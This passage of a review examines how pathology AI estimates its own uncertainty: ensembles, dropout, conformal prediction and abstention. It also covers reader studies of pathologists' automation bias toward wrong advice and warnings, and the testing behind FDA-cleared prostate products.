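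*Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods. Ensembles did best, altering the image was often nearly as good, and dropout was the least useful. The scores detected 70% to 90% of the models' errors. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers were also flagged, since a program that flagged everything would detect 100% of errors. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also found that the scores added only a little information beyond the top probability.

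### When every network makes the same mistake

In this invented example, five networks trained on the same prostate slides each give two patches a probability of being benign. One patch shows a borderline gland and the other shows a lymphoma, which was missing from the training slides.

| Network | Borderline gland | Lymphoma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
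| 4 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The five networks' predictions differ for the gland, so the software withholds its answer. For the lymphoma, their predictions are almost identical, and all are wrong. This could happen if nearly every cancer in the training slides formed abnormal glands. Each network could then have learned to identify cancer by such glands, which a lymphoma lacks. Training fifty networks on the same slides would not help, because all fifty would have the same gap in their training.

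Oh and colleagues warn that uncertainty from ensembles or dropout can be falsely low on images far from the training data. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens trained models to tell normal lymph node from breast cancer metastases, then tested them on lymph nodes containing lymphoma. The test is demanding because lymphoma grows from the same kind of cell that fills a normal lymph node.

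Uncertainty separated the lymphoma from familiar lymph node tissue with an AUROC of 0.868 for ensembles, 0.883 for dropout and 0.917 for the best network with several output branches. Uncertainty was therefore usually higher on the lymphoma, but with an ensemble, a random lymphoma sample would still have a lower uncertainty score than a random familiar sample about 13% of the time. Linmans and colleagues point out that the branched network also needs only one run per image. A 2023 follow-up from the same group, which Oh and colleagues cite, tested lymphoma again, along with colon tissue on prostate slides.

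Dropout performed better than ensembles on the lymphoma but was the weakest method in Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' comparison, so a method that does well on one task may not do well on another.

### Dropout on lung cancer slides

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022), Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues used dropout to decide when a model should answer. Their model distinguishes lung adenocarcinoma from lung squamous cell carcinoma. They trained it on 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and ran it 30 times on every patch.

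Earlier studies chose their cut-offs after seeing the uncertainty scores of the test slides, which makes a method look better than it would be in practice. Dolezal and colleagues used only training data to pick the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, then tested it on lung slides from CPTAC and the Mayo Clinic and on tumours from other organs.

| Test | Accuracy of a standard model answering every case | Share answered with dropout | Accuracy on those answers |
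|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers, CPTAC | 85.3% | 66–100%, depending on the amount of training data | 97.5% |
| Lung cancers, Mayo Clinic | 94.1% | 71–95%, depending on the amount of training data | 100% |
| Squamous cancers of other organs | 98.6% | 66.0% | 99.8% |
| Adenocarcinomas of other organs | 76.3% | 59.4% | 95.2% |

(The two accuracies on the lung slides are for models trained on all 941 slides.)

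The team also ran the model on 4,015 tumours of other organs, none of them adenocarcinomas or squamous cancers. The model withheld its answer on 78.5% of them and confidently mislabelled the rest, as mentioned earlier, with 450 labelled "adenocarcinoma" and 412 "squamous".

The method did better on ambiguous images. The team generated artificial images halfway between the two lung cancers and added them to the training and validation data with random labels. The model answered confidently on at most 0.8% of these artificial slides. The random labels had taught it that such images could be either cancer, but it had learned nothing about the unrelated tumours. Dropout also did not help when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in training. This is discouraging for rare diseases, although the largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer, too few to be conclusive.

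The way the software combines patches could make it overlook tumours on damaged slides. It sets aside the patches with high uncertainty, then calculates the slide's uncertainty from the rest. This suits a program that chooses between two cancers, because the patches it sets aside often show benign lung. But a program that looks for cancer could also set aside a blurred tumour patch, which would have the same effect as masking the tumour. The remaining patches, sharp and benign, would then give the slide low uncertainty.

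### Conformal prediction with 99 slides

The cut-offs in these studies separate good answers from bad ones reasonably well, but they come with no promised error rate. Conformal prediction adds one. Instead of a single diagnosis, the software gives a set of possible diagnoses, and the developers choose how often that set may fail to contain the correct one. For an error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

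1. The laboratory collects 99 slides with known diagnoses that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. The software gives each slide a score, 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A slide with a probability of 0.97 for its true diagnosis scores 0.03.
3. The software sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.60.
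4. For a new slide, the software calculates the score that each diagnosis on its list would have if it were correct. It keeps those that score 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

These are four invented slides and the resulting sets:

| Slide | Benign | Low-grade cancer | High-grade cancer | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign tissue | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Benign |
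| Cancer of uncertain grade | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Low-grade or high-grade |
| Badly blurred tissue | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Empty |
| Lymphoma | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Benign |

The software answers when the set contains exactly one diagnosis and passes the case to the pathologist when it contains several or none.

If the new slide comes from the same population as the 99 calibration slides, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. Ties can only raise this chance. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets.

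The 10% limit on missed diagnoses is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. If a new scanner makes the model less accurate, correct diagnoses will tend to score higher than they did in calibration, and more than 10% of the sets will miss the correct diagnosis.

Even when 90% of the sets contain the correct diagnosis, fewer than 90% of the single answers may be correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets miss the correct diagnosis, and 400 sets contain all three possible diagnoses. Those 400 cannot miss, so all 100 errors fall among the other 600, an error rate of about 17%. The 90% figure is also an average over all patients, so the sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of benign slides but only 70% of cancers. Developers can prevent that by calibrating each diagnosis separately.

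### A disease that is not on the list

The software gives the lymphoma in the table the set "benign". No set could have been correct, because the software can output only its three diagnoses and lymphoma is not one of them. Raising the promised coverage to 99.9% would still leave no chance that the set contains the right diagnosis.

Prediction sets can't contain the correct diagnosis when the disease is missing from the list, but overall coverage may barely change. If 2% of new slides show such diseases and the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 0.98 × 90%, or 88.2%. A laboratory that checked only this figure might attribute the shortfall from 90% to chance.

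Conformal prediction can still protect such a patient if the model spreads its probability over several diagnoses, because the set of predicted diagnoses will then be either empty or too large to be useful. However, this protection is not mathematically guaranteed.

### Conformal prediction on prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested conformal prediction on a prostate model built from two ensembles of 30 networks. They used 837 of 7,788 biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm for calibration and the rest for training. They calibrated benign tissue and cancer separately, and set the confidence level for detecting cancer at 99.9%.

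One test used 794 ordinary biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners. Another used 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, either benign changes that resemble cancer or rare forms of prostate cancer.

| | Ordinary biopsies | Unusual tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
| Errors if the model answers every case | 14 (1.8%) | 44 (25%) |
| Withheld | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Answered | 619 | 36 |
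| Errors among the answers | 1 (0.2%) | 3 (8%) |

A safety check should withhold answers for most unusual biopsies, as this one did. But Olsson and colleagues report an error rate of 2%, which is three errors out of all 179 biopsies. The system answered only 36 of them, so 8% of its answers were wrong, about fifty times the rate on ordinary biopsies.

The system declined to answer on 106 of 108 benign look-alikes and called the other two cancer, so it identified none of them correctly on its own. Of 71 rare cancers, it detected 33, declined to answer on 37 and missed one. The model would have missed ten if it had answered every case. The test included only three small cell cancers, and the system detected one and declined to answer on the other two.

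Olsson and colleagues explain that an empty set typically means a case is very different from the training data. Neither test produced an empty set when the system looked for cancer, even on the unusual tissue, probably because the confidence level was so high. At 99.9%, a diagnosis needs only a small probability to enter the set, and one of the two diagnoses always has a probability of at least 50%. Unfamiliar tissue can therefore only produce a set with both diagnoses or a confident single answer.

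The calibration set, which contained 366 cancers, was also too small to guarantee 99.9%. By the counting rule above, even a cut-off at the highest of 366 scores guarantees only 366/367, or 99.7%, and a guarantee of 99.9% requires at least 999 cases. The observed rate of one error in 794 biopsies is consistent with 99.9%, but the calibration did not guarantee it.

Grading was much harder. At a confidence of 67%, the level experts use to define a consensus, the system gave a correct single grade for 174 of 354 cancers (49%) and an incorrect answer for 98 (28%). It gave several grades for 72 and none for 10. If all 98 incorrect answers were single grades, more than a third of its single grades were wrong.

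### New scanners and laboratories

Olsson and colleagues also tested the model when the condition behind the guarantee did not hold. They trained it only on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 slides from another. The error rate exceeded the guaranteed rate at every confidence level. The guarantee also failed on two sets of slides scanned with a different scanner, 330 from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway.

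However, the method could detect the new scanner after about 49 biopsies and the new laboratories after 10 and 12, by statistically comparing new predictions with the calibration cases. Such an alarm signals that the system needs recalibrating with the laboratory's own slides. It does not identify the biopsies that the system has already got wrong, and only a shift that affects many cases triggers it, so one lymphoma a year would go undetected.

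*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared foundation models on tissue scanned with several scanners and found that their results still depended on the scanner. A laboratory that changes scanners therefore has reason to collect new calibration cases, whichever encoder it uses.

Staining can have a similar effect. *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* (2026) used an ensemble to outline scar tissue in liver biopsies. Its Dice scores were 0.83 to 0.90 on the groups of patients used in training and lower on a new group with very different staining. The paper reports that maps of the ensemble's uncertainty remained informative on the new slides. Such maps could direct a pathologist to doubtful areas.

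### Abstention with foundation models

In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined conformal prediction with a filter for unfamiliar slides. Their system, TRUECAM, distinguishes the same two lung cancers as Dolezal and colleagues' model. It uses a network layer that keeps very different images far apart, which helps it recognise slides outside its task. It also discards ambiguous patches.

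With an older type of network and a target coverage of 95%, TRUECAM gave no answer for about 15 patients and reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4. Part of this improvement came from the new layer, which alone raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5% before the system withheld any answers. Versions built on foundation models, including UNI and CONCH, made fewer errors to begin with and withheld fewer answers at the same coverage.

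The team then mixed lung cancer slides with an equal number of slides from other cancers. The original models often classified the other cancers as lung cancer. TRUECAM's filter detected them before the diagnosis step, and its error rate stayed about the same as on lung cancers alone. The conformal step could not have caught them, because no prediction set could have contained the right answer. The results for the one-slide detector in the previous section suggest that tumours of other organs are easier to recognise than a rare lung tumour.

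Another approach uses disagreement between foundation models. *When Foundation Models Disagree* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALIFUSE, which trains a separate classifier on each of five encoders and calculates confidence from the slide-level results and from how consistent the evidence is across parts of the slide. On seven tasks, including tumours of the kidney, brain and soft tissue, its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better than those of any single encoder or a plain average of the five.

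Different encoders learned from different slides, so they are less likely to share a gap in their training than five copies of one network. But the five classifiers still learn from the same labelled slides and choose from the same list of diagnoses. When all five agree, CALIFUSE uses the probabilities of the most confident one. For the invented lymphoma patch, that rule would give 96% benign instead of the average of 94%.

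Developers also have to decide how many errors to catch. *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system that grades HER2, a protein used to guide breast cancer treatment. The system runs its network 256 times per sample with dropout and has a separate uncertainty cut-off for each grade. The team chose cut-offs that caught more than 30% of the errors on its validation samples while keeping as many correct answers as possible. Cut-offs chosen this way can still miss more than two thirds of the errors.

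### Accuracy and the share of cases answered

Any program can raise its accuracy by answering only easy cases. In this invented example, it withholds 180 of 1,000 biopsies:

| | Ordinary | Difficult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors if all are answered | 9 | 30 | 39 (3.9%) |
| Withheld | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Answered | 800 | 20 | 820 |
| Errors among the answers | 8 | 6 | 14 (1.7%) |

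Accuracy rises from 96.1% to 98.3% because the program withholds its answer on most of the difficult cases, and the accuracy figure no longer includes them. The program is no better at difficult cases, and still gets 30% of them wrong when it answers.

Dolezal and colleagues' results on adenocarcinomas of other organs suggest the same pattern. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 95.2% when the model withheld its answers on 998 of 2,456 slides. Assuming the dropout model would have made as many errors overall as the standard one, it would have been right on about 49% of the withheld slides, no better than chance. But on squamous cancers the same calculation gives 96%, so withholding answers on 238 slides avoided about nine errors.

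Researchers can show the whole trade-off by ranking the cases by confidence and calculating the error rate as the program answers more of them. Suppose it answers four slides, starting with the one it is most confident about, and gets only the third wrong. The error rates after each slide are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. If only the fourth answer were wrong, they would average 0.06. Shen and colleagues use this kind of average, called the area under the risk-coverage curve. A lower value means that the errors lie among the least confident answers. This measure is useful for comparing methods, but a laboratory will use only one cut-off and needs the results at that cut-off.

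For that cut-off, a report should give both the share of cases withheld and the error rate among the answers, with the number of cases behind each. Olsson and colleagues' main result would then read "1 error in 619 answers, with 175 of 794 biopsies withheld". The same figures for each scanner, rare disease and type of artefact would show which patients the software leaves to the pathologist. It is also useful to estimate how many withheld cases the model would have got wrong. For the ordinary prostate biopsies, the estimate is about 13 of 175, if the one remaining error was also among the original 14 errors.

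The benefit to patients depends on what happens to the withheld cases. Olsson and colleagues estimated that combining their system with human review would raise the AUROC for cancer from 0.997 to 0.999, but they assumed that an expert in prostate pathology would read every withheld biopsy. Many laboratories have no such specialist, and the unusual tissues that the system withheld most often are also hard for pathologists to diagnose.

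## Experiments on how pathologists respond to wrong advice and warnings

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a pathologist to recognise when the software's result is wrong or incomplete. Automation bias and anchoring can make this harder. Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice over one's own correct judgement. Anchoring is a partial version, in which a number or diagnosis already on the screen pulls a person's judgement towards it. Several experiments have measured how pathologists respond to wrong advice, but their response to warnings about artefacts or unfamiliar tissue appears to be untested.

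### Estimating tumour cells with a fallible program

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The participants first judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with a program's estimate, marks on the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its result. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

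The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value, since direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), the program was wrong and so was an expert who had been right without it. In 29 others, good advice corrected a wrong estimate. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though it reduced the average error, which fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown.

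The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the program was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among estimates where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement. But some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold anyway, because people often change their estimate when they judge the same image again. A second round without AI would have shown how many.

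To measure anchoring, the team fitted a formula to the assisted estimates:

*final estimate* ≈ 0.55 × *own earlier estimate* + 0.44 × *program's estimate*

If we ignore the formula's constant term, an expert who estimated 20% alone and then saw 40% from the program would settle on about 29%, crossing the threshold without fully accepting the advice. The program's weight dropped to 0.30 when its estimate was further from the reference than the expert's own, so the experts discounted bad advice but did not ignore it. These weights may overstate anchoring, since a second look at the image can move an expert towards the true value, and so towards the estimate of any reasonably accurate program.

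Time pressure raised the weight pathologists gave the program's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias was no more frequent, with 19 cases in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure (an average of 27.8 points, against 19.4), but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely.

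More experienced participants relied less on the program, as did those who had been more confident when working alone, although the second effect was weak. Participants who were more confident in their assisted estimates had followed the program more closely. A pathologist's confidence after seeing the AI result is therefore poor evidence that they checked it.

The program in this experiment had learned from one breast cancer dataset, and the team attributes its wrong advice to differences between that dataset and the others. Artefacts and rare diseases did not cause the errors, so applying the results to a folded slide or a lymphoma is an inference, and the effect there could be smaller or larger. An obvious fold might make a pathologist suspicious of the software, whereas an unfamiliar tumour might make them less sure of themselves and more willing to follow its advice.

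### How often wrong advice replaces a right answer

A larger trial makes it possible to calculate the rate among the readings at risk. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with AI. The AI was wrong on 15 cases, which gave 120 assisted readings:

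| Same pathologist without AI | Right with wrong AI advice | Wrong with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 12 |
| Wrong | 4 | 82 |

Guo and colleagues report the 12 harmful changes as 0.2% of the 5,264 assisted readings. But in only 34 of those readings did the AI give wrong advice to a pathologist who had been right alone, and the pathologist switched to the wrong answer in 12 of them (35%). The overall harm was small because the AI was rarely wrong. It might be wrong much more often on a batch of badly prepared slides, and the 35% would then be a more useful guide to the risk, though it comes from a small sample.

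The bottom row of the table shows that pathologists working alone were right in only 28% of the readings on these 15 cases, so the AI tended to fail where they also struggled. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this situation, which also involved 28 experts and tumour cell estimates. Participants moved closer to the program's estimate when it resembled their own mistaken one, and their confidence tended to rise. A fold or a deceptive tumour that misleads both the pathologist and the software could likewise leave the pathologist surer of a wrong diagnosis.

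Other reader studies also found that wrong advice does harm. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, Kiani and colleagues (2020) found that a wrong prediction from the assistant divided the odds of a correct diagnosis by about four. A pathologist who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 50% of the time. The effect held at every level of experience.

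The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes indirect supporting evidence from radiology, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice, but they show that experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions without eliminating it.

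### Readers who saw a confidence score

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* comes closest to testing warnings in pathology. Eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. The screen showed the predicted diagnosis, a confidence percentage, a "high" or "low" confidence label and an optional heatmap.

The six low-confidence cases mentioned earlier, in which pathologists adopted the model's mistakes, were invasive cancers that the model had called something less serious. One had crushed tissue, four had been cut at an awkward angle, and one had cancer beneath a normal surface. The eight pathologists missed these cancers in a total of 19 AI-assisted readings. In apparently five of those readings, the pathologist had found the cancer without AI. The less experienced pathologists tended to accept even badly wrong predictions, despite the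 "low" confidence label. One specialist rejected a prediction of low-grade change and chose high-grade change, which was still wrong but closer to the correct diagnosis.

This shows that a low-confidence label can fail to prevent an error. The label may still have kept the pathologists from missing more cancers, but the experiment could not test this because every assisted reading included the label. AI improved agreement with the reference diagnoses when its confidence was high, but agreement stayed about the same when its confidence was low. The pathologists may have given low-confidence predictions less weight, or those predictions may have been too poor to help. The paper proposes a pop-up alert for such cases but does not test one.

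In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 participants to look for dividing cells in images of a brain tumour. A permanent banner reminded them to rely on their own judgement, and right-clicking any AI suggestion opened a card with a heatmap, confidence scores and similar examples. Of the 29 people who used the AI, 14 never opened a card. When participants had answered correctly without the AI and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 26% of the time on average. No group worked without the banner and cards, so their effect is unknown.

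A permanent warning banner is the same on every slide, so a pathologist cannot use it to identify which results to doubt. Experiments with chest X-rays also suggest that a general warning is not enough. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

Newer studies have not filled the gap. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) gave pathologists a probability and a confidence heatmap together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. In Guo and colleagues' trial, the pathologists did not see the model's confidence. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* also notes that little prospective research in pathology covers confidence thresholds, failures or rules for referring cases.

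Warnings can also make people reject good advice. In the randomised trial *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked whether a prescription contained the right medicine. Those whose AI displayed its uncertainty were more likely to reject a correct medicine that the AI had advised them to accept. A test of warnings in pathology would therefore need to count the correct AI results that pathologists reject as well as the errors they catch.

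### What each kind of warning lets the pathologist do

A warning is most useful if it leads to a specific action. The forms of warning differ in the actions they allow and in when it makes sense to show them.

| Warning | What the pathologist can do next | Case for showing it before the pathologist reads | Case for showing it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: "No result for this slide" | Read without AI, order a new scan or section, or consult a colleague | The laboratory can replace a bad slide first | A refusal may make an ordinary case seem abnormal |
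| Outline of the analysed tissue | Read the tissue outside it and have the software analyse that part | Shows which tissue the software has not checked | Serves as a final check for omissions |
| Marked region: "Unfamiliar tissue here" | Examine the spot and order a special stain | Makes a tiny lesion harder to overlook | The pathologist searches the whole slide before the mark draws their eye |
| Stated reason: "Out of focus" | Choose a remedy that fits the cause | Staff can rescan before the pathologist starts | A plausible but wrong reason cannot shape the first reading |
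| Number: "Confidence 55%" | Give the AI's diagnosis more or less weight | Qualifies a diagnosis that is already on the screen | The pathologist first forms an opinion without the AI's diagnosis |

Software that refuses to give a diagnosis cannot anchor the pathologist to a wrong one, an advantage no other form of warning has. None of these reader studies included software that withheld its answer, so nobody knows how carefully pathologists would read such cases. Consulting colleagues looks promising. Gu and colleagues combined the AI-assisted answers of three randomly chosen participants by majority vote, and these groups kept 96% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The study calculated these votes afterwards, and using three readers per slide would be expensive, but a laboratory could reserve this for slides on which the software gives no result.

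An ordinary heatmap may make a wrong prediction seem better supported. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw a heatmap and a yes-or-no decision from the AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. A mark for tissue that the software could not interpret would have to look different from a mark for suspected cancer.

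Giving reasons for a warning carries a similar risk. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment outside pathology in which people became more accurate after seeing an AI's prediction, but explanations then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. A pathologist can check "out of focus" at a glance, so it is a safer reason than "unlike the training data", which is harder to check and suggests no remedy. The unopened cards in Gu and colleagues' study also suggest that the reason should be on the main screen.

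Warnings about the state of the slide contain no diagnosis, so showing them early carries little risk. A confidence score normally comes with a diagnosis, which is a reason to hold both back. The review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends an independent first reading before any AI overlay appears. In *iSight* (2026), pathologists labelled protein stains before they saw the AI's labels. When the two disagreed in one of the datasets, the pathologists kept their own label 63% to 71% of the time. The reported figures do not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Because people often stick to an answer they have committed to, reading first could protect against bad advice but also lead pathologists to reject good advice.

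### A biopsy with one core left out

Suppose a prostate slide holds three cores, two benign and one containing a small cancer. The core with the cancer is pale, and the tissue detector marks it as background. The grading model analyses only the two benign cores and returns "benign, 97%".

Without a warning, the pathologist sees a confident benign result that appears to cover the whole slide, with no sign that the software never analysed the pale core. A pathologist who reads all three cores carefully may still find the cancer, but one who is in a hurry, or who takes the pale core's few odd glands for a harmless variant, may rely on the benign result.

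If the screen also showed "low confidence", a separate check on the amount of tissue would have to trigger the label, since the model never received the third core. The pathologist would know from the label only that something was wrong. They might look again at a crowded gland in the first core, order a stain for it, and then sign the case out as benign.

When the analysed area is outlined, two cores have a line around them and the third does not. The pathologist can read the third core knowing the software has not checked it, and can ask for a new analysis with a corrected outline. The "benign" result remains accurate for the two cores it covers. The line only helps if the pathologist knows what it means, so adding the words "one piece of tissue not analysed" would make the omission harder to overlook.

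The closest evidence comes from radiology. In *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, nine readers assessed lymphoma scans on which software had outlined the disease but sometimes left out diseased areas. Trainees missed the omission in 3 of 15 readings, while consultants noticed every one. The outlines showed where the software had found disease, not which tissue it had analysed, so an unmarked area did not necessarily need a second look. Outlining the analysed tissue might therefore work better, but this has not been tested on pathologists.

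### Frequent alarms and missing ones

People who get many false alarms may start to dismiss every alarm, which is known as alarm fatigue. The reader studies described here were too short to measure it. Gu and colleagues' participants, for example, finished the assisted round in about 23 minutes on average.

Guo and colleagues' results show how easily the conditions for it could arise. All 15 wrong predictions were among the 242 cases in the lowest of three confidence bands. Attaching a warning to every case in that band would have flagged all the errors, but 227 of the 242 warnings (94%) would have appeared on correct predictions. Most alarms from detectors for unfamiliar tissue would also be false at the settings described earlier.

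A stricter threshold would produce fewer warnings but miss some errors. Another option is to make some warnings more intrusive than others. A pop-up may be justified when a whole core is missing from the analysis, because this is uncommon and always worth checking. For small folds, which appear on many slides, a faint outline that the pathologist can switch off would be less distracting.

When software gives fewer warnings, pathologists may instead take the absence of a warning as a sign that the result is safe. In the PET/CT study, readers' confidence in finding disease rose with AI even on scans where the software had missed some disease. But pathologists are not always falsely reassured. In the larynx study, the model mistook three precancerous lesions for invasive cancer, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three errors.

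False reassurance could outweigh the benefit of warnings, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and pathologists without a warning system correct 60 of them. With a warning system, they correct 90% of the errors that carry a warning but only 30% of the rest, because they have come to trust the AI when no warning appears. Pathologists would then correct more errors with the system only if it flagged more than half of them.

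| Errors that carry a warning | Left uncorrected despite a warning | Left uncorrected without a warning | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| 50 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 | 49 | 52 |

On these assumptions, a detector that misses more than half of the errors leaves patients worse off than no detector. The break-even point depends on how much less carefully pathologists read when no warning appears, which none of these experiments measured. A display could lower the risk by listing the software's checks, for example "Focus checked, tissue outline checked, rare disease not checked", so that pathologists would at least know what had not been checked when no warning appears.

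## Products in use and what their documents tell the pathologist

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer on prostate biopsies, and created a new device category for it. By May 2026 only one other product had joined the category, according to the listing *FDA Product Code QPN*. The documents for these products caution generally about poor slides, but the products differ in whether they also warn the pathologist about the particular slide on the screen.

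### What the products are meant to do

Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a page in a database of device approvals, contains the text of FDA's review of the first product. FDA (2025) cleared the second, Galen Second Read from Ibex Medical Analytics, as equivalent to the first. FDA has also authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which belongs to a different category because it predicts the course of a cancer that a pathologist has already diagnosed.

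| | Paige Prostate | Galen Second Read | ArteraAI Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | Prostate needle biopsies with the routine stain | The same, from cases first diagnosed as benign | The same, from untreated men of 55 or over whose cancer has not spread |
| Result | "Suspicious" or not, with a mark on the most suspicious spot | Alert and heatmap for suspected adenocarcinoma | Ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from the cancer |
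| Pathologist's role | Reads the whole slide and decides before seeing the result | Makes the first diagnosis, then reviews flagged slides | Confirms the cancer, picks the slide with the highest Gleason score and approves the report |
| Main caution | Do not use the result as the primary diagnosis | Do not use the result to rule out cancer | Correct results depend on the quality of the image |

Pathologists use both Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read after making a diagnosis. This order offers some protection against anchoring, and a cancer that the software misses does not change the first diagnosis. In its announcement of Paige Prostate, FDA names the software's supporting role and the pathologist's own evaluation as the safeguards against wrong results. These safeguards are less effective if pathologists read less carefully because they know a second check will follow.

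### Slides left out of the tests

In one of the two main tests described in FDA's review of Paige Prostate, the software worked alone on 728 slides from different patients. It flagged 294 of 311 cancers in the right place (94.5%), flagged eight but marked the wrong spot, and classified nine as benign. It raised false alarms on 25 of 417 benign slides, which the review attributes to blur from uneven tissue thickness, pen marks and other artefacts. The false-alarm rate was 8.1% on slides from 217 outside laboratories and 3.3% on slides from the hospital that had supplied the training data. The review gives no cause for the nine missed cancers.

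In the other test, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, first without the software and then with it. This time the company left out slides on which a pathologist had found blur, folds or other artefacts that made the tissue hard to interpret, so the test could not measure how pathologists respond when the software makes a mistake on such a slide. The review does not give the number of slides left out.

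The exclusion is defensible because a laboratory should replace a slide that nobody can interpret, but someone has to notice the damage first. Paige Prostate processes each new scan automatically, and according to FDA's description, quality control follows the scanner's instructions and the laboratory's own rules.

The excluded slides are probably among those the software is most likely to get wrong. Artefacts explained the software's false alarms in the first test, and in the error review described earlier, a different prostate model missed three high-grade cancers on slides with substantial crushing and folds. Slides with milder damage presumably stayed in the test, so the test's results still apply to most of the imperfect slides a laboratory produces.

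A smaller experiment shows that rescanning the same slide can change the software's result. An operator scanned 36 benign slides three times on the same machine, and the software raised at least one false alarm on four of them. With one scan on each of three machines, that number was six. Results for 35 cancer slides varied less, with one miss across all the repeated scans.

With the software, the pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, while specificity hardly changed. Most of the gain came from slides that they moved from "no cancer" to "defer for more information", which counted as correct for slides with cancer. The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be substantially smaller, because most patients have several cores and pathologists can order special stains.

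The second product, Galen Second Read, had a clearer drawback. According to a summary by Innolitics, it raised pathologists' sensitivity by 3.5 percentage points but lowered their specificity by 3.2. In 1,000 slides, 100 of them with cancer, pathologists would find three or four more cancers and raise about 29 more false alarms.

### Rare tumours in the documents

In both of Paige's main tests, about half of the cancer slides were "challenging", meaning they had no more than 0.5 mm of tumour. The review also counts slides with atrophy, precancerous change, treatment effects and a few suspicious glands that fall short of a cancer diagnosis. It gives no separate figures for ductal or small cell carcinoma, lymphoma or metastases from other organs, so readers cannot tell from the overall sensitivity how often the software misses these cancers.

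FDA's rules for this category require test samples that represent "the entire spectrum of challenging cases likely to be encountered". A disease that a laboratory sees once in several years is arguably not likely to be encountered, so a company could meet this requirement without testing its product on that disease.

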